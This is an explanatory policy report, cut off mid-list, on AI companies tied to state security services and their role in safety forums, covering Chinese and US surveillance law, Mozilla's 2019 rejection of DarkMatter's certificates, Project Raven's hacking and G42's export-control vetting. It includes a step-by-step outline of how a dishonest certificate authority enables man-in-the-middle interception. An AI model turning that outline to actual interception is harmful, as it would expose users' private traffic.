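# AI firms with ties to state security services: their place in governance forums and the risks of sharing safety information with them

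## What counts as a security tie, a governance forum and safety information

Some companies that develop AI have close links to a state's security services (its intelligence, signals-intelligence or secret police agencies). In some cases a government owns the company, and in others it buys surveillance tools from the company or has the legal power to demand its help. Several of these companies also take part in summits, voluntary pledges, standards committees and other forums where governments and developers try to agree on how to make AI safe.

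The presence of these firms in governance forums creates a problem of trust. A company with a capable model has knowledge other developers want about how such models fail, and it can use what it learns from them to make its own products safer, but it may also pass that information to a security service. A report of a software flaw, for example, can help the maker repair the program or a hacker break into it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives another example: tests of whether a model could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involve national-security information, which could leak to a partner.

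A state-linked firm is a company that a state owns, funds, directs or can legally compel to a degree that matters for its conduct. Without the condition about degree, the term would cover the whole industry, because every company answers to some state's laws.

### Five kinds of tie

A state can get a firm's knowledge most directly by owning or controlling the firm, since officials who appoint the managers can ask for a file without a legal order. For example, China's Ministry of State Security runs CNITSEC, a centre that tests software for weaknesses, according to academic research cited in *China’s Cybersecurity Law Gives the Ministry of State Security Unprecedented New Powers*, an article by the private threat-intelligence company Recorded Future. The article also cites a 2009 US State Department cable, which records a suspicion rather than a finding that China may conduct intelligence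 operations using the flaws the centre discovers. Officials who control an organisation can direct it, but control does not show how often they do, and a state fund with a small stake may have no more say than any other investor.

A legal duty to assist the government applies to firms whether or not they want to cooperate. US phone companies and internet providers, for instance, must give the government access to traffic on the internet's "backbone" when it invokes a surveillance law (Grayer, 2026, *FISA*). Such a duty shows the minimum a firm could be required to do, but not whether the firm would volunteer help or go to court before complying.

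A contract ties a firm to a security service as its supplier. A firm that earns much of its income from a service has a reason to please it, but a contract to supply software does not oblige the firm to report what competitors said at a standards meeting. Article 12 of China's intelligence law allows such ties by letting the country's intelligence agencies form cooperative relations with organisations and entrust work to them. Payment does not prove that a firm helps willingly, because the US surveillance law just mentioned obliges the government to pay companies, at the going rate, for help that it has compelled.

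Past surveillance or hacking is evidence of a firm's actual conduct, while the other ties show only what it could do. When well proven, it is the best single guide to future conduct, but the proof is often weak. Recorded Future attributed the hacking group APT3 to the Ministry of State Security in May 2017, but this was a private company's judgement about a group of hackers. A government's formal accusation would be stronger evidence, and a conviction or an admission stronger still. Firms also change owners, managers and products, which makes an old record a weaker guide to the present business.

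Hiring people from intelligence agencies is the weakest of the five signs. People leave government for ordinary careers, and AI developers have good reason to hire someone who knows how foreign services steal. The sign is stronger when the person still belongs to a service, so a forum needs to know whether the service can still give an employee orders. For example, Recorded Future reports that Wu Shizhong, a former director of CNITSEC, identified himself with the ministry even in his work as a deputy head of China's national committee on information-security standards.

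### What the law can make a firm do

China's legislature passed the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017) in June 2017. Under Article 7, organisations and citizens "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", as translated in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017). They must also keep any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that support when they carry out their work lawfully. Officers may enter restricted places and examine files (Article 16) and requisition communications equipment and buildings (Article 17). Anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime.

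A May 2017 draft of China's intelligence law explicitly listed companies among those required to help, but the final text refers only to "organizations". Tanner saw the change as a softening, though he doubted that foreign businesses would gain much from it. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national knowledge centre on China, sees it as a deliberate choice to cover every type of organisation. Her reading fits the words better, since nothing in the final text exempts companies. She says the law covers foreign companies' operations in China but not their parent companies abroad, and can plausibly extend to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The US government's counterintelligence centre (NCSC 2023) also warned that Chinese security laws may compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to assist intelligence efforts. A Western developer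 with a laboratory in Beijing is therefore somewhat exposed too.

The law requires agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations, and forbids them to exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets. Article 27 gives anyone the right to report abuses, and the authority that receives the complaint must investigate promptly. But the phrase "according to law" limits the agencies only if somebody outside them can enforce it, and the law gives no court a role in approving a demand. Tanner found no procedure for suspending an improper demand or suing over it, and no definition of "intelligence" or "obstruct". Tanner also found that companies might be able to complain only to the agencies themselves.

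Article 7 is cited often, but it is unclear how much its text matters in practice. Carlsson argues that it confirmed an existing practice based on custom and the power of the party-state, and that Chinese companies were no freer to refuse before 2017. If she is right, narrowing Article 7 would offer no reassurance. She also cites no case in which an agency used the law to extract technical information from a company. The law is good evidence that companies would find it hard to refuse a request, but poor evidence of how often agencies make one.

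Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the natural comparison, because it too compels private companies to help in secret. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, sets out a sequence:

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence jointly authorise, for up to a year, the targeting of foreigners whom they reasonably believe to be outside the country, in order to collect foreign intelligence.
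2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, reviews their certification and the rules for choosing targets, handling the data and searching it. It normally has thirty days. It does not approve targets one by one, and in an emergency collection can start before the review.
3. The two officials send written directives to companies, which must "immediately provide the Government with all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection.
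4. A company that objects may ask the court to change or cancel the directive. A judge gives the petition a first look within five days of receiving it and, if it needs full review, rules within thirty. The judge can side with the company only if the directive breaks the statute or some other law.
5. Either side may appeal to a special review court and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Defiance of a court order can count as contempt.

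The directives go to "electronic communication service providers". The U.S. Code's *Definitions* includes phone carriers, email services, remote computing services and, since April 2024, almost any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Congress exempted hotels, homes and restaurants, among others. A developer that runs a chatbot and stores its users' conversations probably fits the definition. The programme has nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026).

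The Chinese duty differs from section 702 in two ways. First, the Chinese duty covers "intelligence work" of any kind, while section 702 covers help with collecting the communications of foreign targets. As written, section 702 would not let a US agency order a laboratory to hand over its safety tests, but the agency could collect emails in which a targeted foreign researcher discusses those tests with the laboratory. Second, an American company can contest a demand before a judge. Tanner notes that companies have also sued over other secret demands, such as National Security Letters.

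That court protects foreigners much less than it protects Americans, so its review offers little reassurance to a Chinese or Emirati member of a forum. The statute forbids deliberately targeting Americans, and many of its rules on searching the data apply only to them. The court's review is also hard for outsiders to check. On 17 March 2026 the court approved another year of collection but, according to press accounts, objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required sign-off. In October two senators complained that the government had missed the legal deadline for publishing the ruling, IBTimes UK reported in *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

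Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, but collection continues under the March order, which runs until March 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026) reports that some carriers had warned they might stop collecting without a statute, for fear of lawsuits. According to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, in the newsletter Banner and Backbone, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that collection had not fallen substantially, but he wanted a prompt renewal so that internet companies would not start to refuse. So far the companies appear to have complied for as long as a court order covered them. That fits the view that they cooperate more out of legal duty than enthusiasm, though nobody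 has yet seen what they would do without the order.

### Forums, by what members learn

A governance forum is any summit, set of commitments, standards body, industry alliance or dialogue in which participants discuss or agree on rules and practices for AI. Forums differ greatly in what members learn that outsiders do not.

| Forum | What membership reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public declaration | Other parties' negotiating positions | Seoul Declaration, May 2024 |
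| Voluntary commitments | Little beyond what each signatory publishes | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| Standards committee | Drafts, and other members' technical arguments | China's committee on information-security standards |
| Closed information exchange | Incidents, attack methods and flaws before the public hears of them | A software maker's early warnings to security companies |
| Access to a restricted model | The behaviour of the system itself, including its weaknesses | Testing by a government institute before release |

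The leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the declaration in the first row (reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The declaration did not require them to hand anything over. Bucknall and colleagues call this "coordination", meaning that parties acknowledge shared views or goals and pursue them separately. They reserve "collaboration" for joint work, such as a testing exercise that the US and British AI safety institutes carried out together. The risk of leaks rises sharply when parties work jointly.

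Developers closely guard the information in the last row, even from friendly governments. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four of them agreed to allow pre-release testing of their models. By late April 2024, three had not yet given the British institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

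Ranking forums by the influence they give members produces a different order from ranking them by access to secrets. A member of a standards committee sees few secrets but can shape a rule that a whole industry will follow. US export law, through the Commerce Department's Entity List, can restrict what Americans may give some of the firms that take part.

State-linked firms and the best-known Western developers agreed to the same Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The sixteen signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Samsung, as well as China's Zhipu and, from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), defines "frontier AI" as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Each signatory promised to publish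 a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a model below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it. The UK government's page for the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that further organisations had joined by February 2025.

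The pledges are voluntary, and the text contains no penalty, no inspecting body and no test of a signatory's ownership or security ties. A state-linked firm that signs gains standing but very little information, because signing does not entitle it to anyone else's secrets. The companies promise only "to work toward information sharing", and the text specifies no channel or recipient.

One paragraph instead covers disclosure by a firm to its own state. Signatories may withhold details from the public where publication would increase risk or expose sensitive commercial information, but they should still share those details with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", as appropriate. The home government is the government of the country where the organisation has its headquarters. The paragraph does not distinguish between a safety institute and an intelligence agency of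 the same government. A firm that signs has therefore agreed to disclosure to its own state, whether it is based in Beijing, Abu Dhabi or San Francisco.

### Safety information, by what it gives away

Safety information is knowledge that people use to make AI systems or software safer. Published policies and safety frameworks are the least risky kind to share, since a security service can read them without any firm's help. Published research is also public, but it carries more risk because it can improve a system's performance as well as its safety. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, as a safety technique that also improved performance.

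Unpublished test methods are more sensitive. A developer that knows the questions in advance can train its model to pass them, and tests for weapons knowledge may reveal what a government considers dangerous. Incident reports are more sensitive still, because a useful account of an attack explains how it worked and often whom it hit. The most sensitive information concerns unrepaired flaws, especially when shared with proof-of-concept code, a working demonstration that an attacker can exploit the flaw. A firm's legal duties matter most for these flaws, and China has separate rules on reporting them to the state.

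The order is only approximate because the recipient matters as well as the content. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish the worry that joint safety work will advance dangerous capabilities everywhere from the worry that it will help a rival catch up. A leading state may therefore refuse to share a method with a rival but be happy for a weaker ally to use it.

Safety information also differs in how long it stays dangerous to share. Details of a flaw may become harmless within months if the maker issues a repair and users install it, but knowledge of how to test a model for help with biological weapons does not become harmless in this way.

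## DarkMatter and Mozilla's refusal to trust its certificates

In 2019 Mozilla refused to let DarkMatter, a cybersecurity company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), vouch for the identity of websites to every user of its Firefox browser. Journalists had linked DarkMatter to state hacking, but the company had passed the required audits, and nobody had caught it abusing the power it already had. The refusal was an early case of a technical body excluding a firm because of its security ties.

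### What a certificate authority can do

When a browser opens a secure (HTTPS) page, it encrypts the traffic so that nobody along the route can read it. Encryption doesn't help if the computer at the other end is an impostor, so the site first presents a certificate, a signed file that ties its name to its encryption key. Organisations called certificate authorities check who controls a site and sign its certificate. Firefox keeps a list of "root" certificates from authorities that Mozilla trusts, and it accepts any site certificate linked to one of these roots by a chain of signatures. A root authority can also sign an "intermediate" certificate, which lets another company issue certificates.

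The weakness of the system is that any authority on the list can sign for any website. The digital-rights group EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation) warned of this in February 2019, when it urged Mozilla to turn DarkMatter down. A dishonest authority could help a spy agency intercept traffic as follows:

1. The agency places its equipment on the route between a user and the internet, for example at a phone company.
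2. The authority secretly issues the agency a certificate for a site such as google.com.
3. When the user tries to open the site, the agency's computer answers and presents the false certificate. The signature is valid, so the browser gives no warning.
4. The agency decrypts the traffic, reads it and passes it on to the real site over a second encrypted connection. The user sees the normal page.

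Engineers call this a man-in-the-middle attack. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of issued certificates, reduces the risk because site owners can look for certificates they did not request. But the logs help only after the false certificate exists, and Firefox did not check them at the time. A bad decision by Mozilla would also have affected Linux and other products that use its list.

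QuoVadis, a certificate company that the larger firm DigiCert later bought, had already signed intermediate certificates for DarkMatter. DigiCert confirmed that it placed no technical limits on them, so DarkMatter could issue certificates as freely as a root authority.

### The reports about Project Raven

Reuters reported in 2019 that a Maryland contractor had recruited Americans, including former US intelligence staff, to help the UAE launch hacking operations under the name Project Raven. In 2016 the Emiratis moved the project to DarkMatter. *Top Level Module Committee Response to Dark Matter Root Inclusion Request Appeal* (Rescorla, 2020) quotes passages of the report in which Americans who worked on the project said that, after the move, it began to target fellow Americans. Raven also targeted the wife of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati activist sentenced to ten years in prison after a secret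 trial. Reuters reviewed programme documents showing that Raven had broken into her phone by June 2017. Raven used Karma, a tool that could get into iPhones around the world.

The Intercept, an American news site, had made related claims in 2016. Its sources said DarkMatter was looking for software flaws it could use to install malware and take over phones and surveillance cameras.

### How Mozilla reached its decision

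DarkMatter applied on 28 December 2017 to add four root certificates to Mozilla's list, two under its own name and two for the UAE. Outside auditors approved its certificate business in October 2017 and again a year later. DarkMatter said Mozilla successfully completed its own policy and technical reviews in January 2019.

The Reuters report led Thayer (2019), who was responsible for Mozilla's certificate policy, to open a public discussion on 22 February, titled *DarkMatter Concerns*, about whether to distrust the company's existing intermediate certificates. If Mozilla distrusted them, it would also refuse DarkMatter's application to add new roots. Thayer wrote that several sources had given "credible evidence" that spying was a key part of DarkMatter's business. He acknowledged that Mozilla knew of no direct evidence of misused certificates, though he thought misuse likely.

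Scott Rea, who ran DarkMatter's certificate business, replied the next day. He said the company worked only on defensive security, secure communications and "digital transformation", and had never run "non-defensive cyber activities against any nationality". He pointed out that DarkMatter had published its certificates in the public logs before anyone required it to.

Participants soon found technical faults. Industry rules require each certificate's serial number to contain at least 64 random bits. One of them, Corey Bonnell, examined 235 DarkMatter certificates and found that the first of the 64 bits was zero in every one, which left at most 63 random bits. The odds of that happening by chance are 1 in 2^235. Thayer later set these faults aside because they would not have been enough to start an inquiry into removing the company, so the decision rested on the spying allegations.

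In a message to Mozilla's public mailing list, Kathleen Wilson, who headed the certificate programme, recalled an earlier mistake. CNNIC, the Chinese state's certificate authority, had applied to the programme in 2009. According to credible reports, it had helped intercept web traffic and had supplied malware to the Chinese government and others. Wilson approved the application because nobody could show that CNNIC had issued a bad certificate. In 2015 an intermediate authority under CNNIC's root issued unauthorised certificates that were used for interception, and Mozilla withdrew its trust. Wilson concluded that a rigid reading of the rules had left users at risk.

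Mozilla's other precedent, the Swedish telecoms company TeliaSonera, had turned out differently. It stayed on the list despite accusations that it had helped governments spy, and as far as Wilson knew, it had never knowingly issued a fraudulent certificate. Two cases are weak evidence of how often a firm accused of helping spies goes on to abuse its certificates, but they show how much users can lose if an authority is dishonest. Wilson gave that more weight.

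After more than four months of discussion, Thayer made his recommendation on 9 July 2019. He answered three questions:

- **Were the allegations credible?** Four independent articles from reputable outlets, published years apart and extensively sourced, gave "some indication" that they were.
- **Did they matter if true?** Mozilla's policy was to judge an authority by the risk to typical users of its products. A year earlier Mozilla had dropped the weighing of benefits against risks, so DarkMatter's value to the UAE did not count.
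- **Could the certificate business be independent?** DarkMatter said it was a separate legal entity and was moving it to a company named DigitalTrust. But DarkMatter's founder, Faisal Al Bannai, controlled both, so Thayer did not believe that they could operate independently.

Thayer recommended that Mozilla distrust all six intermediate certificates, refuse the four roots and reject any new request from DigitalTrust. He would still let DigitalTrust issue certificates, but only under an established authority that kept the private keys (the secret codes used for signing) and checked for itself who controlled each site. The Emirati firm could then stay in business but could not issue a false certificate on its own.

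Kathleen Wilson accepted the recommendation. She compared Mozilla to the guarantor of a large loan, who should be very sure of the borrower because there is no remedy if the borrower defaults. By this reasoning, Mozilla can reject an applicant that has not earned its confidence without having to prove misconduct.

DarkMatter and DigitalTrust appealed, and a committee of Mozilla's technical leaders rejected the appeal on 24 February 2020. The committee considered only whether it had been reasonable for Thayer to conclude that the allegations were credible and that they would put users at risk if true. Rescorla, who wrote for the committee, conceded that a firm that hacks will not necessarily issue false certificates, but said "it does not seem implausible either".

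Mozilla's standard was therefore a credible allegation and a plausible route to serious harm. That would not be enough for a court to convict anyone, but Mozilla was deciding whom to trust with its users' traffic, and under its policy it could refuse any certificate authority.

### The objection to judging a firm on press reports

DigitalTrust protested that 508 audit controls had counted for less than "a single media allegation" about work that it said neither it nor DarkMatter did. It called the reasoning circular, because news coverage had shaped Mozilla's opinion and journalists could then cite that opinion as confirmation. It also alleged bias against the UAE and demanded that Mozilla apply the new standard to every certificate authority that worked closely with a government.

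The complaint about a single allegation is weak. Thayer cited four articles, and Reuters had interviewed people and seen internal documents. The audits did not address the allegation because they covered only how DarkMatter issued certificates.

The complaint about consistency is stronger. In its appeal, the company pointed out that other authorities, such as Sectigo, also had complicated owners. Until early 2019, Sectigo had the same private-equity owner as NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, and Mozilla did not remove it. The appeal committee replied that a sibling company's alleged misconduct can reasonably count against an applicant, but this does not explain why such misconduct counted only against DarkMatter. Mozilla could have answered the objection by publishing a rule on common ownership and reviewing every authority under it. Without such a rule, a firm from a less familiar country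 has reason to suspect that its nationality counted against it.

The exclusion also did little harm. The committee saw no sign that people in the UAE were unable to get certificates, although DigitalTrust said Mozilla had denied Emirati customers the protection everyone else enjoyed. Mozilla might have needed stronger evidence if there had been no other supplier.

### What former staff admitted in 2021

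Much better evidence of the hacking appeared two years after the decision. In the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of September 2021, prosecutors agreed to drop charges against Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke after three years if the men kept to its terms. One charge was conspiracy to commit computer hacking and fraud with stolen login credentials. The other was conspiracy to violate arms export controls, according to The Hill's *Former U.S. operatives agree to $1.68M settlement over mercenary hacking charges*. Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000, sums based on what they had earned from their Emirati employer. They also gave up any future US security clearance and promised never to work for the UAE's security services again.

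The men admitted the facts under oath, though the agreement is not a conviction. Their group hacked for Emirati government agencies and gave them access to data from thousands of targets around the world. In 2016 Baier bought two phone-hacking tools from American companies, one for about $750,000 and the other in a package costing over $1.3 million. Both were "zero-click" tools, meaning they worked without the phone's owner touching anything. The improved version of Karma succeeded in 90 to 95 percent of attempts until the phone maker updated its software in August 2017.

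The statement of facts does not name the Emirati company, but other court documents point clearly to DarkMatter. In a civil suit over the hacking, DarkMatter Group (2025) confirmed that Baier held supervisory posts there from about January 2016 to November 2019, the same dates the statement gives for his time at the unnamed company.

These admissions are hard to reconcile with what Rea told Mozilla. DarkMatter's best defence may be that the government ran the operations and the company only supplied staff. Immergut (2025), in *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, cites testimony that the three men were on temporary assignment to an Emirati government group. However, they kept their DarkMatter email addresses and benefits, and according to the 2021 statement, the company itself paid for the phone-hacking tools, which goes beyond supplying staff.

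In her civil suit, Loujain Alhathloul, a Saudi women's rights activist, alleges that DarkMatter hacked her iPhone while she was in the United States in late 2017. The UAE arrested her the following March and sent her to Saudi Arabia, where, she says, interrogators tortured her and mentioned details of her private messages. In August 2025 Immergut, a federal judge in Oregon, let the hacking claims proceed and dismissed a separate claim of persecution. The ruling does not establish that the allegations are true, because a judge assumes they are at that stage. DarkMatter denies the allegations, which remain unproven. EFF, which campaigned against the company's certificates, is among those representing Alhathloul.

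The press reports were right on their main point, that DarkMatter staff hacked phones for the UAE. But the admissions concern phones, malware and stolen credentials, not web certificates. Mozilla's prediction that the company would misuse its certificates is still untested, partly because Mozilla's refusal to trust them removed the opportunity.

### What hiring former intelligence staff shows

The Raven case is good evidence that such hiring can transfer skill. According to the 2021 statement, the Emirati company lacked the expertise to hack until it used higher pay to recruit managers from the American contractor. The managers kept working in the same building with the same computers. Such skill also serves defence. DigitalTrust said that DarkMatter regularly reported unknown software flaws to companies including Cisco and Sony, and a firm needs people who understand attacks to do that well.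 A forum can therefore infer more from such hiring about what a firm could do with sensitive information than about what it intends to do.

The case gives much less support to the idea that former staff stay loyal to their old service. Who paid the men and gave them orders mattered more than where they had once worked. Baier took orders from an Emirati agency and was prosecuted by the US government, although the careers of DarkMatter's employees would have suggested American influence over the company. The American contractor had warned the men that they could not lawfully provide these services without a US licence, but they went ahead.

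Documented conduct was a better guide than background, because people with similar careers behaved in opposite ways. Some of the contractor's employees objected to sharing protected information with the Emirati company, and others later described the project to Reuters. Gericke had served in the military but never in US intelligence, so a check for former intelligence officers would have missed him. The same caution applies to the former officials whom American AI firms employ and to Peng Xiao, now chief executive of the Emirati AI company G42, whose earlier links to DarkMatter drew US attention, according to NDTV.

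US law has since put limits on this kind of work. Under the earlier rule, former intelligence employees only had to report jobs with foreign governments for up to two years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*. Congress tightened the rule twice in 2022. Under the US Code's *Title 50*, people who held designated sensitive posts now cannot do security-related work for any foreign government for 30 months, and can never do it for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria. The ban also covers security or intelligence jobs at companies that a foreign government controls or largely finances. Former employees must report such jobs every year indefinitely, and a deliberate breach can bring five years in prison. An agency head can waive the ban if that would not harm national security.

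Even these limits would probably not have stopped the move to DarkMatter. The UAE is not on the permanent list, and Baier and Adams had joined the American contractor by 2012, so the 30 months would have run out well before 2016. But the ban might have kept them from working on the earlier Emirati contract, and the reporting duty would have required them to tell their former agencies where they had gone.

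## G42: from surveillance allegations to a seat in AI safety agreements

G42, founded in 2018, is an Abu Dhabi technology group that runs data centres, rents out computing power and develops AI models. Press reports have linked it to ToTok, a messaging app that American officials reportedly regarded as an Emirati spying tool. G42 nevertheless signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and in July 2026 the United States allowed it to buy the most advanced AI chips without an export licence.

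G42 won that trust mainly by cutting its visible ties to China and accepting controls on its chips. Those steps addressed Washington's fear that American technology would reach Beijing, but did much less to address the older worry that the company might help the UAE spy on its residents and critics.

### Who runs G42

G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. His control of the company is its best documented security tie, but no public evidence shows that he has used that control to obtain its files.

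The sheikh also heads MGX, a state-backed investment fund that G42 helped to found. MGX owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. As of 19 November 2026, its Anthropic shares alone had gained about $20 billion on paper, according to Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. A forum that excluded G42 would still include companies in which the sheikh's fund has invested, although owning shares does not entitle the fund to those companies' unpublished safety tests.

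NDTV Profit reports that American scrutiny of G42 also extended to its chief executive Peng Xiao's past at DarkMatter. Peng gave up his US citizenship for Emirati citizenship. US national security officials have also criticised his links to companies that they say contribute to China's military and to human rights abuses. This criticism concerns his associations rather than anything G42 did.

The link to DarkMatter may go beyond one executive. G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of the company after the 2019 scandal, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS by four researchers who visited the UAE in late 2024. The risk depends heavily on which parts G42 took. It would be small for a team that protected bank networks, but a team that broke into phones would bring those skills and perhaps its customers too.

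### The ToTok allegation

ToTok, an app for free messaging and voice and video calls, appeared in 2019. The UAE had not previously allowed an app for internet calls, so ToTok had little competition there. It also had users in Europe, the United States and the wider Middle East.

On 22 December 2019 the New York Times reported that ToTok was a spying tool, citing its own investigation and US officials familiar with a classified intelligence assessment. According to DW's *ToTok app 'spying tool' for UAE* (2019), the officials said that the UAE used the app to follow the conversations, movements, relationships and appointments of those who installed it. If the officials were right, the state did not have to break into these phones the way Project Raven had, because people installed the app themselves.

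Some of the links between ToTok and G42 are weaker than others. The newspaper reported, in an article carried by The Independent, that its technical analysis and interviews suggested ToTok's publisher, Breej Holding, was probably a front company affiliated with DarkMatter. The analysis and the US assessment also connected ToTok to Pax AI, a data-mining firm with offices in the same building as the UAE's signals-intelligence agency. Other press reports named G42 as ToTok's sole registered shareholder. A shareholding is a stronger link than a shared building, but it does not show who could read users' messages.

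ToTok's developers denied spying on anyone. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores, but neither publicly confirmed that it was used for spying. Apple told Fortune (2019) that it was investigating, and Google cited only a "policy issue".

The allegation that ToTok was used for spying is better supported than a rumour, because American officials had little reason to invent a charge against a close ally. But the evidence is much weaker than the sworn admissions in the DarkMatter case. The officials were anonymous and their assessment was classified, so neither G42 nor an outside expert can test it. A forum would be justified in asking G42 about its part in ToTok, but not in treating the spying as proven.

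### Cutting ties with China

US officials mainly feared that American technology sold to G42 could end up in Beijing, because the company had business relationships with Chinese companies and used Chinese telecoms equipment. Some officials also said that companies in G42's portfolio had ties to Chinese military and intelligence firms.

G42 responded in late 2023. A senior representative told the CSIS researchers that in November it had "willingly" sold its stakes in the Chinese companies ByteDance (TikTok's owner), xFusion (a server maker) and Honor (a phone maker). In December Peng told the Financial Times that G42 could not work with both sides. The company also said it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, including equipment from Huawei.

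There is stronger evidence for the hardware removal than for the other step. Microsoft officials said their staff had visited G42's sites and watched workers remove Huawei equipment. Microsoft was not a neutral witness, because it wanted the deal to go ahead, but it also had the most to lose if the equipment was still there. A G42 representative admitted that much of the hardware had already lost a good deal of its value, so the removal cost the company less than the headline figure.

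The sale of shares is less convincing. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese investments had moved to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees, so he still had a say over them. CSIS called this more a reorganisation than a true divestment. It also found it odd that China had not complained about the removal of its equipment, as it had when other countries did the same. CSIS thought the two governments might have a quiet understanding, though China's silence is weak evidence of one.

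Another gap lies outside G42. The state-owned phone company e& owned 40 percent of Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE. In February 2024 e& signed a new agreement with Huawei on energy-efficient networks, including data centres. The researchers could not tell whether that work might involve data centres that American companies run. Emirati officials told them that the UAE was separating from China only in AI and did not intend to give up its wider trade with the country.

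### Microsoft's investment and the assurance agreement

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies signed a binding security framework that they had worked out in consultation with the US and Emirati governments, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*. The governments also made an assurance agreement, which sets security conditions for access to technology.

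The agreement led G42 to build what it calls a regulated technology environment. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud subsidiary Core42, told a US security conference in July 2026 that the environment had a physical and a "logical" side, The National reported. The physical side guards against diversion of the chips to another user or country. The logical side controls who can log in to the systems. G42 needs both because a customer abroad can rent a chip's computing power over the internet while the chip stays in Abu Dhabi.

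G42 gave the CSIS researchers documents describing the controls in more detail. The company checks customers against US restrictions and applies the closest scrutiny to those who train frontier models. It keeps records, accepts inspections and must tell the Commerce Department if it breaks the terms of an export licence. It also says it voluntarily adopted more than 100 security controls from a US government standard. Semafor, a news site, reported that contractors for the US Defense Department test the Microsoft-run centres for weaknesses that China could exploit.

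The researchers toured one of G42's data centres and found no reason to dispute the claim that its security matched that of a normal American commercial site. But they thought many of the controls were standard practice, and they could not judge without more technical detail whether these would stop a foreign intelligence service. The UAE embassy had helped to arrange some of their meetings, so they saw the company partly as it wanted to be seen. A G42 executive complained that compliance had made the company's costs too high and that it was losing customers to less strict competitors, which suggests that the controls have some effect.

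The Microsoft deal reportedly bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance and requires it to get Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries. The surveillance ban bears directly on the ToTok allegation, but Semafor's report is the only public source for the ban. The public does not know how the contract defines surveillance or what Microsoft would do about a breach.

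In February 2026, G42 announced plans to develop an "enhanced assurance framework" for American AI chips. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told a congressional committee that G42 would use cryptographic tracking and check who the end users were. These measures would let American policymakers see whether anyone was using G42's chips improperly, Combs reported in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (2026). Helberg called the framework a voluntary pilot that other large companies might copy.

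### The CIA's assessment

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the CIA had examined G42 before the United States agreed to trust it. The agency sent Jonny Gannon, an officer with more than twenty years' service, to Abu Dhabi in 2023. He worked under diplomatic cover at the embassy and studied G42's leaders, technology partners and security practices. His inquiry covered Sheikh Tahnoon, Peng and the firm's past connections with Chinese technology and surveillance businesses.

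Gannon then became a channel through which Emirati officials learned what G42 would have to do before Washington let it have sensitive technology. G42 reduced its exposure to China, replaced Chinese equipment and accepted extra security requirements, which helped make Microsoft's investment possible. According to the newspaper, the operation ultimately eased American suspicions.

An intelligence agency's assessment is stronger evidence than a company's own assurances, because the agency can draw on intercepted messages and secret sources. But the CIA has not published its conclusions, and outsiders know of this assessment only through a newspaper. The officer's double role also makes the assessment less independent, since he had some stake in G42's success once he was helping the company meet Washington's demands.

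The CIA wanted to know whether the UAE could keep American technology away from China, and even a thorough and favourable report would have covered only that question. The United States might be content with an ally that guards its chips well and also spies on its own dissidents. Officials in Washington disagreed even about the risk from China. Some argued that a refusal would push Abu Dhabi towards Beijing, while others warned that the chips had military and intelligence uses and that the UAE still did a great deal of business with China.

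### The July 2026 export rule

The US Commerce Department sorts countries into groups that determine which American goods they can receive without a licence. On 10 July 2026 it moved the UAE from two groups used to flag concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons into group A:5, which contains Washington's closest partners in export control (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026).

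The rule keeps the licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to the UAE, but exempts three kinds of buyer:

- Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, with no end date. The exemption does not extend to state-owned corporations or government contractors.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
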